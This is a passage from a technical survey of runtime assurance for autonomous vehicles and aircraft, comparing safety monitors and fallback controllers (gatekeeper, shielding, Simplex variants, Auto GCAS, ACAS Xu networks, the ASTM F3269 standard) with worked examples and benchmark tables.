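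Shielding and barrier functions kept the robot safe but never let it reach the goal. Each time the obstacle approached, the robot retreated to the recess. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the recess during the obstacle's first pass and then drove to the goal.

To see why, suppose that the goal is 6 seconds from the recess and that the obstacle will next sweep this stretch in 8 seconds. Under shielding, the robot must be able to return to the recess before the obstacle arrives, so it must turn back after about 4 seconds, even though it could reach the goal in 2 more. With gatekeeper, switching to the fallback after 6 seconds is valid because the robot will then be at the goal and can stay there.

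#### A clear lane and a blocked escape

The third simulation uses a detailed car model with eight state variables, including tyre forces, on a straight road with five lanes. The untrusted controller keeps the car in its current lane, which is clear, at 10 m/s. The fallback steers it to a designated lane that is also clear, but the car must cross a lane where another vehicle is moving.

Shielding and barrier functions made the car change lanes unnecessarily, while gatekeeper let it drive straight on. Shielding activates the fallback, here a lane change, when waiting one more step would make it fail. When the other vehicle is about to block the lane change, shielding therefore makes the car change lanes while it still can, even though only the lane change itself creates the danger.

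| Measure | Barrier functions | Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: command kept | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: time per decision | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Highway: command kept | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: time per decision | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

Kim and colleagues cut gatekeeper's decision time to 1.3 milliseconds in the hallway and 3.0 milliseconds on the highway by checking many switching times in parallel. The sequential version was also fast on the highway, because it tries the longest switching time first and that one was valid.

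The figures are averages over only five trials per scenario, with random starting conditions for the vehicle. The highway trials all used the same obstacle configuration. The untrusted controller never put the car in danger in that scenario, so a car with no safety system would also have scored 100 percent, and the test measures needless intervention rather than protection. The percentages also somewhat disadvantage barrier functions, because a slight correction to a command counts the same as replacing it entirely.

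gatekeeper's advantage also depends on good predictions. In the hallway, it may simulate the untrusted controller for up to 10 seconds and the fallback for another 12. The obstacle moves at a steady speed, which makes it easy to predict, but a pedestrian could change direction several times in 22 seconds.

#### More than one way out

Another remedy is to give the vehicle several fallbacks. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim and colleagues argue that a single fallback can become unsuitable when sensors reveal a new obstacle or the road turns slippery. Their method checks a library of fallbacks against the latest map and repeats the check whenever the map changes. A manoeuvre that was safe on the old map may be unsafe on the new one, so even if some fallbacks pass one check, all of them may fail the next.

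They report fewer failures than with single-fallback filters in simulations of indoor corridors, a highway with sudden changes in friction, and a quadrotor among moving obstacles. They also ran the method on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a real quadrotor avoiding virtual obstacles.

### Race cars with a camera-driven network

If the untrusted controller is a neural network that steers from camera images, simulating it for several seconds is difficult because the monitor would also have to predict the images. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, avoid this with a lookahead rule for one-tenth-scale race cars. The monitor assumes that the current command stays fixed for one second and computes every position the car could reach. It switches to the fallback if any of these positions touches a wall, an obstacle or the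 path another car would follow at its current velocity.

Musau and colleagues tested the rule on three untrusted controllers: one that follows the centre line, one that steers for the widest gap, and a network trained to imitate the first from images. The fallback is a version of the gap-following controller that drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within half a metre. They did not verify the fallback, so the system as a whole has no safety guarantee.

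The collision tests took place in simulation, with five one-minute runs per setting. Runtime assurance eliminated all collisions for the centre-line controller, which without it had crashed in every run in several settings. The network's results were mixed, and the table shows the share of its runs that ended in a collision with obstacles on the track.

| Speed | Two cars, unprotected | Two cars, protected | Three cars, unprotected | Three cars, protected |
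|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 m/s | 100% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 1.5 m/s | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The gap-following controller performed much worse with runtime assurance in two-car runs at 0.5 m/s. The unprotected car never crashed, but the protected one crashed in all five runs, and the results were the same without obstacles. This may be because the fallback's top speed is below the other car's 0.5 m/s, so a protected car could block a faster one behind it. But that would apply to the other controllers too, and the centre-line controller had no collisions in the same setting.

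Stopping can keep a vehicle from hitting a wall, but a moving car can still hit it once it has stopped. Musau and colleagues discuss inevitable collision states, in which every possible command leads to a crash, for example after another car swerves into the vehicle's path. Ruling out these states would require predicting without a time limit. In further experiments, they eliminated all collisions by predicting much further ahead than one second, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

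Uncertainty about the car similarly reduces the network's time in control. With exact model parameters and an exact position, the network was in control 80 percent of the time. An uncertainty of 10 percent in the parameters made no difference, but 30 percent reduced the network's share to 45 percent. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share was 77 percent with exact parameters and fell to 1.6 percent with 45 percent parameter uncertainty. At that level, the predicted set had grown to about 240 times its original area, so it almost always touched something.

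The experiments on physical cars mainly tested how fast the calculation ran. On the car's onboard computer, it averaged about 10 of the 25 milliseconds allowed, and fewer than 2 percent of checks missed their deadline. The real track was little more than 2 m across at its widest, so the monitor often classified the car as unsafe.

### A delivery robot that must stay on the pavement

Jäger and colleagues measured how well a fallback works on a physical robot. Their task has no obstacles, but the robot must stay within 1 m of its path, as if there were a wall on either side. The robot has two certified fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster.

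The simulations used the same equations as the certification and reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds, with 1,000 trials per setup. Predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path. Having both fallbacks let the untrusted controller stray slightly further before the switch, to an average of 0.44 m instead of 0.39 or 0.41 m with only one.

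On the real robot, single-step prediction failed badly. The table shows the largest deviation across three circular paths, again with injected faults.

| Steps predicted | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.05 s) | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 5 (0.25 s) | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The certification equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot did not move as predicted. Looking further ahead compensates by triggering the switch earlier, but the number of steps comes from trial and error, not from the proof. With ten steps and both fallbacks, the violations occurred when the robot changed directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. The extra fallback thus reduced safety in this setting, although it was harmless in the idealised simulation.

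Jäger and colleagues then tested a network trained to imitate a human driver, on an urban route with a 12-step prediction. Excluding the start and end sections, the robot's largest deviation from its path in each of three runs was between 0.37 and 0.41 m. The fallbacks intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, at the last sharp bend. Because the network needed little help on this route, these runs are weaker evidence that the fallbacks protect the robot than the tests with injected faults are. The decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

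### Obstacles that the network misses

The rules so far work only if the monitor has the obstacles' positions. If these come from the same neural network that drives the car, the monitor will miss any obstacle that the network misses. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by members of the group behind *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore gives the monitor its own detector, which runs a conventional algorithm on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

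The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This also limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 m. The detector then finds an obstacle 1 m high from 40 m away, and a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can safely drive at up to 20 m/s. For an obstacle 0.6 m high, the distance is 20 m and the limit about 14 m/s.

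Perception Simplex brings the car to a full stop for any missed obstacle it classifies as critical. It has no lane information, so it also stops for obstacles beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the monitor use the lane markings detected by the driving network. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

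Safety designs normally do not let the monitor rely on unverified information. The paper allows it only if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into the network's obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies, but an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the monitor. The original guarantee still holds if obstacle detection is the only function that fails.

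If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, but the newer one, *Synergistic Simplex*, carries more risk. Suppose a lane fault has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident directly and a 20 percent chance of misleading the monitor, and an uncorrected missed obstacle has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident. When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 55 percent without a monitor, 10 percent with Perception Simplex and 19 percent with *Synergistic Simplex*.

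Simultaneous failures of lane and obstacle detection may not be rare. They process the same sensor data, so glare could affect both even if neither uses the other's output. The evaluation assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles.

The tests in the CARLA driving simulator make the network miss an obstacle by replaying commands from a run on an empty road. Each system drove ten times in each of two situations:

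- With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected network crashed every time. Both monitored systems always stopped in time, but neither ever finished the route, because a run ended once the car had stopped.
- With the obstacle in a nearby lane, nobody crashed. The unprotected network always finished, Perception Simplex finished once in ten runs and *Synergistic Simplex* seven times.

A car that has stopped for an obstacle needs a way around it. In a separate test in the nuPlan simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planner, which could then choose a new path. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The driving network in CARLA could not accept the obstacle's location, so no test combined this feedback with the use of lane markings.

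### Avoiding collisions without completing the task

The hallway robot and the stopped car were safe but did not reach their destinations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) treats this as a failure that a monitor should prevent. It defines a mission by the checkpoints a car must pass, its goal, the areas it must not enter and a limited fuel budget. A command can carry no collision risk and still make the mission impossible, for instance if the car drives past the turn to a checkpoint and no longer has enough fuel to go back.

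The monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if every predicted state satisfies the usual limits on distance and time to collision and leaves the mission achievable. Otherwise, a fallback follows the lane and slows down.

The tests used highway-env and a planner that sometimes issued faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, crossing a forbidden area or wasting the budget. There were 108 runs per method.

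| Method | Missions completed | Runs entering a forbidden area | Fallback uses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, collision safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Lookahead, collision safety only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission check of the present state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission check with lookahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The monitors that check only collision safety inevitably detected none of the mission faults, because they have no information about checkpoints or fuel, and the injected faults are exactly those the new monitor is designed to detect. Comparing the two mission monitors is more informative. The one that checks only the present state detected many faults but did not improve the completion rate, because by the time it detected them it was often too late to recover. Predicting one or two steps ahead raised the rate to only 52 to 54 percent, while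 predicting four steps ahead raised it to 72 percent and longer predictions added almost nothing more.

The benefit was similar for a learned controller. Tsai and Hariri used, without retraining, a driving network that others had trained by reinforcement learning. In 36 runs per method, it completed 28 percent of missions alone, 25 percent with a collision-only monitor and 75 percent with the mission monitor.

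In all 30 failed runs analysed, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also violated the driving safety limits, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Slowing down in a lane does not bring a car back to a missed checkpoint, and stronger fallbacks that can plan a new route remain future work.

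## Aircraft avoiding the ground and each other

Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot stop to avoid a collision, though it can climb. In the fourth scenario of the series by Miller and colleagues, one aircraft follows another among buildings, and a single safety controller has to keep the follower clear of the leader, the buildings and the ground. Fighter aircraft already carry an automatic system for avoiding the ground, so this scenario can be compared with real flight more closely than the others.

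### The three-dimensional scenario

Six numbers describe each aircraft: its coordinates *x* and *y*, altitude *z*, heading ψ, pitch γ and speed *v*. In the usual form of this model, known as a Dubins plane, the aircraft always moves in the direction its nose points:

- Position: d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos γ cos ψ, d*y*/d*t* = *v* cos γ sin ψ and d*z*/d*t* = *v* sin γ.
- Heading, pitch and speed: dψ/d*t* = ω, dγ/d*t* = Γ and d*v*/d*t* = *a*.

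The controllers command the turning rate ω, the pitch rate Γ and the acceleration *a*. The leader flies circles or ellipses, and the follower aims for a point a distance *d* behind the leader and δ below it. With the subscript L for the leader, the untrusted controller is:

- ω = ω_L + *v*_L (*k*₁ε_y + *k*₂ sin(ψ_L − ψ))
- Γ = *k*₄(γ_ref − γ)
- *a* = *k*₃(*v*_L − *v*)

The turning command works as it does in the two-dimensional case, with ε_y as the sideways error. The angle γ_ref points from the follower straight at its target, which makes the pitch command dangerous near the ground. A follower that is 50 m too high and 500 m short of its target gets a pitch command of about 6 degrees nose down. At the same height error but only 10 m short, the command is 79 degrees nose down.

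The safety controller is similar but aims for a point at the leader's altitude and sets the acceleration to zero. This higher target takes the follower away from the ground, but it removes the vertical gap between the two aircraft and so is slightly closer to the leader. If *d* is 100 m and δ is 50 m, the safety controller's target is 100 m from the leader, compared with 112 m for the untrusted controller's.

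The safety controller's zero acceleration is a bigger weakness, as it was in two dimensions. A follower flying straight behind the leader keeps its closing speed under the safety controller. The untrusted controller, with *k*₃ = 0.5 per second, removes a closing speed of 20 m/s within 40 m.

The obstacles are polytopes, which are flat-sided solids. A list of linear inequalities defines each one, and a point lies inside if it satisfies all of them. A box-shaped building needs six inequalities, and flat ground needs one, *z* ≤ 0.

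### High usage with a larger margin

Miller and colleagues again flew three variants with different starts, and no rule had a violation.

| Measure | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage share | 66% | 65–66% | 86–89% |
| Minimum time to collision | 373–374 ms | 482–530 ms | 639–667 ms |
| Time per decision | 361–375 ms | 178–193 ms | 3.3–3.8 ms |

This is RLRTA's best result in the series. It used the untrusted controller more than either lookahead rule did and also stayed further from a collision. The two acceleration commands may explain this. When the follower is too fast, a lookahead rule that predicts danger switches to the controller that doesn't brake. RLRTA's network was trained on the outcomes of its choices, so it could learn that the untrusted controller is sometimes safer.

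The three variants provide less evidence than three independent tests. SimRTA's usage share was 66.15 percent in all of them, and its margin varied by one millisecond, so the changed starts seem to have led to nearly the same encounter. The 100 runs with random parameters are more informative. RLRTA again reached 89 percent, while ReachRTA fell to 48 percent, and neither had a violation. RLRTA also kept the follower closer to the leader, at a mean distance of 391, compared with 651 for ReachRTA.

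With a reward for time in the target region instead, RLRTA's usage share was 59.5 percent and the mean distance 388. Usage differed by thirty percentage points between the two rewards, but the follower flew at almost the same distance. Many levels of usage were safe here, so the network had a wide choice, unlike in the scenario with an obstacle in the plane, where both rewards produced similar usage.

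The lookahead rules are too slow for this scenario. An aircraft flying at 150 m/s covers 29 m while ReachRTA makes a 193-millisecond decision, 54 m while SimRTA makes one, and about half a metre while RLRTA does. SimRTA took about twice as long as ReachRTA, although simulation was the faster method in the smaller scenarios. The number of obstacles may have contributed, since SimRTA has to check every simulated path against each of them.

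### A fallback that slows down and climbs

RTAEval includes its own three-dimensional scenario, which Miller and colleagues call GCAS (ground collision avoidance system). The unsafe set consists of the ground and a ball around the leader. The untrusted controller may accelerate to catch up. The safety controller slows down, whereas the later study's fallback would keep its speed, and it pitches up regardless of the leader's altitude.

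Decisions were much faster in this scenario. With a single follower, SimRTA took 6 milliseconds per decision and ReachRTA took 48. ReachRTA therefore just fits into the 50-millisecond time step, and the 40-second flight took 39 seconds to compute. Measuring the results afterwards took another 31 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds in the planar scenario, because distances to a polytope are slow to calculate.

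The later scenario has several obstacles and a different fallback, so SimRTA's 6 and 361 milliseconds are times for different problems. They don't show that either rule became slower between the two studies.

Slowing down and pitching up is an effective escape for a Dubins plane because its pitch rate does not depend on its speed. At a pitch rate of 0.2 radians per second and a speed of 200 m/s, it pulls out of a dive along an arc with a radius of 1,000 m. Halving the speed halves both the radius and the altitude lost.

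A real wing produces less lift at low speed. With the wings level and a lift of *n* times the aircraft's weight, the flight path turns upwards at the rate *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*v*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the speed stays constant during the pull, an aircraft that starts in a dive at angle γ₀ loses

(*v*²/*g*) ln((*n* − cos γ₀)/(*n* − 1))

of altitude before it flies level. Suppose that an aircraft can produce at most five times its weight in lift at 200 m/s. Maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so at 100 m/s it can produce only 1.25 times its weight. The table compares the two models for a 30-degree dive.

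| Speed | Altitude lost, Dubins plane | Altitude lost, limited lift |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 134 m | 134 m |
| 150 m/s | 100 m | 164 m |
| 100 m/s | 67 m | 437 m |

The models agree at the highest speed but diverge at lower speeds. An aircraft that slowed to 100 m/s before pulling up would need more than six times the altitude the simple model predicts. If it pitched up harder to compensate, the wing would stall, meaning the airflow would separate from it and lift would fall.

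### Sixteen variables instead of six

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a more realistic test model, of the F-16. Thirteen of its variables describe the aircraft: speed, the angles at which the air meets it from below and from the side, three angles of orientation, three rates of rotation, three position coordinates and engine power. The other three are accumulated errors that the flight controller uses to make corrections.

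The added variables represent delays that the Dubins plane leaves out. A Dubins plane can enter or reverse a turn instantly, but a real aircraft has to bank so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. To turn at 3 degrees per second at 100 m/s, it needs a bank of about 28 degrees. If it rolls at 15 degrees per second, it takes almost two seconds to reach that bank and nearly four to reverse from a left turn to an equally tight right turn.

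A diving aircraft also loses altitude while it rolls level. At 30 degrees and 200 m/s, it loses 100 m per second of rolling, and the pull-up in the table then takes another 134 m. A switching rule that ignored one second of rolling would therefore intervene at little more than half the necessary height.

Engine power is a separate variable because thrust lags the throttle. A follower closing on its leader at 20 m/s gets 20 m nearer each second until it begins to slow. The switching rules remain valid despite these effects, but a recoverable set computed for the Dubins plane contains states from which an F-16 could not recover.

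### Intervening at the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses one recovery manoeuvre, in which it rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system commands this manoeuvre only at the last instant when it can still prevent an impact. The pilot can override the system but does not need to activate it.

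According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain map. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position. Like model predictive shielding, it tests whether the fallback would still work.

Intervening late is important because fighter pilots fly low and steeply on purpose. Suppose the system took over whenever the aircraft was within ten seconds of the ground on its present path. In the 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, it would interrupt the pilot at 1,000 m, although recovery takes only 234 m, with 100 m for a second of rolling and 134 m for the pull-up. A pilot interrupted that often may well switch the system off.

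The warnings left the student pilot little time to react over Arizona in May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a recorded voice called out "altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The aircraft was falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so the two warnings were about three seconds apart. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover, and Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder, so both the student and the system contributed to the final part of the climb.

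The record since then is good, though the published counts are hard to compare over time. AFRL reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel's F-16s would soon receive the system. It quoted the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who gave the same totals as minimums. The repeated figures may mean no F-16 has needed saving recently, or that nobody has updated the count.

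The total also covers only F-16s. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was reportedly upside down when the software took over and that finished its recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. The article calls this the only completely confirmed save of a stealth fighter and mentions two other F-22 incidents.

A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system could not prevent, so it does not give a failure rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 pilot deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

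### Avoiding an aircraft that also moves

Unlike terrain, another aircraft can turn while the monitor is predicting its path. Mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, according to AFRL, which has developed a combined system, Auto ICAS, for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft. Aircraft using it exchange their position, speed and altitude so that they can choose compatible escape maneuvers.

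AFRL completed successful flight tests of the combined system in 2017, but the system could not enter service until the radio link used in those tests was replaced with a fast, encrypted one. Communication between aircraft was therefore a greater obstacle for this system than the switching rule. The benchmark scenarios avoid this obstacle by giving the follower the leader's position.

*A Verification Framework* gives a formula for how early an escape must begin. In its example, a drone under an untrusted controller has to stay at least *D* away from an intruder. Both fly at up to *V*, the drone can accelerate at *A*, and the monitor checks at least once every τ seconds. The NASA slides for *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* put the necessary distance at

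*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)).

The square root is the time the drone needs to move *D* sideways from rest. The aircraft may approach each other at 2*V* during that time and during the wait for the next check. With *D* = 50 m, *V* = 20 m/s, *A* = 4 m/s² and checks every half second, the sideways movement takes 5 seconds, and the escape must begin when the aircraft are 270 m apart, although the unsafe distance is 50 m.

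The escape manoeuvre must also end in a flight pattern that stays safe indefinitely, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that the aircraft fly in circles that do not intersect. At 100 m/s and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, each circle has a radius of 1.9 km. Two aircraft at the same altitude that must stay 1,500 feet apart can circle indefinitely if the centres of their circles are at least 4.3 km apart. Without such a pattern, a monitor can only show that the aircraft will not collide within the monitor's prediction time.

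### ACAS Xu: from a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Researchers often use it as a test case for neural networks because its designers first produced the logic as a table, which provides a reference for the networks' outputs.

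The logic uses seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft
- the speed of the aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

The designers treated avoidance as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, with a large penalty for collisions and a small penalty for unnecessary or reversed turns. They worked backwards to calculate a score for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the scores and selects the advisory with the best one.

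A table with seven dimensions would need ten million entries for every advisory even if each quantity had only ten possible values. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores and cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. Their training penalised errors unequally, because a small error in a score is harmless unless it changes which advisory scores best.

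The version that became a common research benchmark consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units. This makes 13,305 parameters per network, or about 600,000 in total. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 2.4 megabytes, whereas the table needed about 2 gigabytes.

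A network that closely matches the table can still differ from it at a critical moment. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a method for proving statements about single outputs, for example that a network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. But collision avoidance depends on a sequence of advisories, and each turn changes the situation in which the system chooses the next advisory. A sequence of individually reasonable turns can keep two aircraft on course to collide.

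In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the cells that could lead to one. If no chain of cells reached back to a normal starting distance, the system would be safe. If a chain did, they made the cells smaller until they either ruled it out or found an actual encounter in which the networks let the aircraft collide.

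They found such collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory instantly and an intruder that flew straight. Rolling into a turn would add the delays described for the F-16, so there is no reason to expect better results from a realistic model. The finding applies to an early set of networks, not to the table or the system in service, but it shows that checking individual outputs is not enough to make a learned avoidance system safe.

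### Learned controllers in flight

Runtime assurance is a way to use such networks without proving them safe. In simulation, Mehmood and colleagues used Black-Box Simplex to check imperfect networks for F-16 collision avoidance. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the checks even a large group of aircraft kept its separation. *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the approach in the air. A flight test includes the sensor errors and delays that a simulation can leave out, but it covers far fewer encounters.

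More recent flights have tested learned controllers on harder tasks. Many of these flights use the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. According to Bailey (2026), in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept*, AI flew it against a human-piloted F-16 in close combat in 2023 and 2024. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that AI on board the aircraft evaded a simulated missile in late 2025.

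In April 2026, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew two more programmes on the X-62A. In one, called "Have Heat", an AI agent steered the aircraft into position to intercept a real T-38 jet. The agent used live data from a sensor pod, whereas earlier tests used simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin. AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026) adds that engineers integrated the agents and tested them on the ground in three months.

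The companion programme, "Have Holidays", is closer to runtime assurance. Bailey reports that it tested a third-party agent together with enhanced safety rules for autonomy. Engineers may know little about how an outside supplier built a controller, so this is when they most need a monitor that makes no assumptions about it.

The US military is also extending these tests to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reported the first flights of an F-16 with a kit that allows AI to control it. The tests are "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises and can intervene. Because that person is a second fallback, engineers cannot tell from a successful flight whether an automatic monitor would have been sufficient. To judge the monitor, they would need to know how often it took over and what would have happened if it had not.

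### What the aviation standard requires

The standard ASTM F3269 describes how a manufacturer can use runtime assurance to get an aircraft with an unproven function approved. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the standard's second edition, which was still going through a ballot when they wrote. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and the fallback the recovery function. A safety monitor and a switch sit between them, and an input manager checks data before the trusted parts use it.

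The trusted monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed, which is the highest level if an autopilot failure could be catastrophic. This is a problem for RLRTA because its switching rule for the aircraft scenario is a neural network with 644,611 parameters, which would count as part of the safety monitor. Using it would mean certifying a learned switch instead of a learned controller.

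The standard also requires that every condition in which the complex function may operate be covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer must add it or prohibit operation under that condition. For the aircraft in the 30-degree dive, a height of 120 m would be outside the permitted range, because the pull-up alone takes 134 m.

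The threshold for switching has to allow for delays as well. That aircraft descends at 100 m/s, so it would lose another 19 m of altitude if the monitor took 193 milliseconds per decision, as ReachRTA did. If control later returns to the complex function, the design must also prevent rapid switching back and forth.

An aircraft may need several monitors, and their recommendations can conflict. For example, a ground monitor may recommend a climb while another aircraft is directly above. The standard requires a clear order of priority, so that the switch always receives a single instruction, but leaves the details to the designer. A priority order does not by itself make the chosen manoeuvre safe, because if the ground monitor always has priority, the aircraft may climb into the one above.

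The standard's examples show that a recovery function need not save the aircraft. In one, a learning autopilot has an automatic fallback, with the human pilot as a further backup. In another, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone must not fly over populated areas, and the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted zone. The drone may be lost, but this meets the safety requirement, which is to protect people on the ground.

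## Fleets and groups of aircraft

In most of the scenarios so far, only one vehicle switches between controllers. In a fleet, every vehicle may switch, and each is a moving obstacle to the others. Checking each pair separately is not enough to keep the whole group safe.

A group of robots can be unable to keep a safe distance even when any two of them could do so on their own. Suppose three robots in a line must stay at least 2 m apart and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The middle one is at rest, and the outer two approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s, each from 2.3 m away. If only one outer robot were present, it could brake while the middle one moved away, and the gap would shrink by only 0.2 m, to 2.1 m. With both present, the middle robot cannot move away from one without moving toward the other. If it stays where it is, each outer robot needs 0.4 m to stop and ends up 1.9 m away,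 which is less than the required 2 m.

The number of possible decisions also grows quickly. With two controllers per vehicle, a central switching rule for *n* vehicles has 2^*n* combinations to choose from. That is 16 combinations for four vehicles, 32,768 for fifteen and more than a million for twenty. At one millisecond per combination, checking them all would take 33 seconds for fifteen vehicles and 17 minutes for twenty.

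### Four followers and one decision-maker

In the Fleet scenario, Miller and colleagues place four Dubins followers in a V behind a leader, with an obstacle in the way. Each follower must avoid the leader, the obstacle and the other three followers. The safety controller steers toward a point farther from the leader, so a follower that switches to this controller drops back.

One follower's fallback can therefore endanger another. Suppose two followers on the same arm of the V fly 40 m and 70 m from the leader, and the fallback moves each follower's target position 30 m further out. If only the front follower switches to the fallback, it heads for the rear one's position, whereas if both switch, they stay 30 m apart. A central rule can make both switch together.

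Miller and colleagues report a single set of starting conditions for this scenario, the one they used to train RLRTA, and give no result for SimRTA. They also ran 100 simulations with random parameters.

| Measure | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|
| Usage share | 53.8% | 46.7% |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.95 ms | 212 ms |
| Time per decision | 876 ms | 6.24 ms |
| Random runs: usage share | 53.8% | 46.8% |
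| Random runs: mean distance to the nearest aircraft | 404 | 276 |
| Random runs: violations | None | None |

ReachRTA is far too slow in this scenario. One decision takes as long as 17 of RTAEval's 50-millisecond time steps, about nine times as long as with one follower and an obstacle. The number of vehicle pairs rises from one to ten between the two scenarios, which may explain most of the increase.

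If the time to collision was really 0.95 milliseconds, ReachRTA avoided a violation by luck. But every other time to collision in the study is a whole number of milliseconds, so this one may be in seconds, which would give ReachRTA the larger margin of the two rules. Its greater mean distance in the random runs fits this reading. But ReachRTA came within 32 milliseconds of a collision in a run with only one follower and an obstacle, so a very small margin is also plausible.

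Rewarding RLRTA for time in the target region raised its usage share only from 46.8 to 47.2 percent. As in the scenario with one follower and an obstacle, ReachRTA's higher usage suggests imperfect training rather than a lack of safe choices.

### Decision times as the group grows

In RTAEval, each follower runs its own switching rule instead of relying on a central one. In the framework's published timings, a decision takes longer as the number of followers grows. The last column is ReachRTA's time multiplied by the number of followers, which gives the time one computer needs to decide for all of them in turn.

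| Scenario | Followers | SimRTA, per decision | ReachRTA, per decision | ReachRTA, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins | 1 | 5.0 ms | 37 ms | 37 ms |
| Dubins | 3 | 11.8 ms | 59 ms | 176 ms |
| Dubins | 10 | 49.8 ms | 114 ms | 1,141 ms |
| Ground avoidance | 1 | 6.1 ms | 48 ms | 48 ms |
| Ground avoidance | 3 | 17.8 ms | 71 ms | 213 ms |

Miller and colleagues list one agent in each ground avoidance row, but the total running time in the slower row matches a count of three followers.

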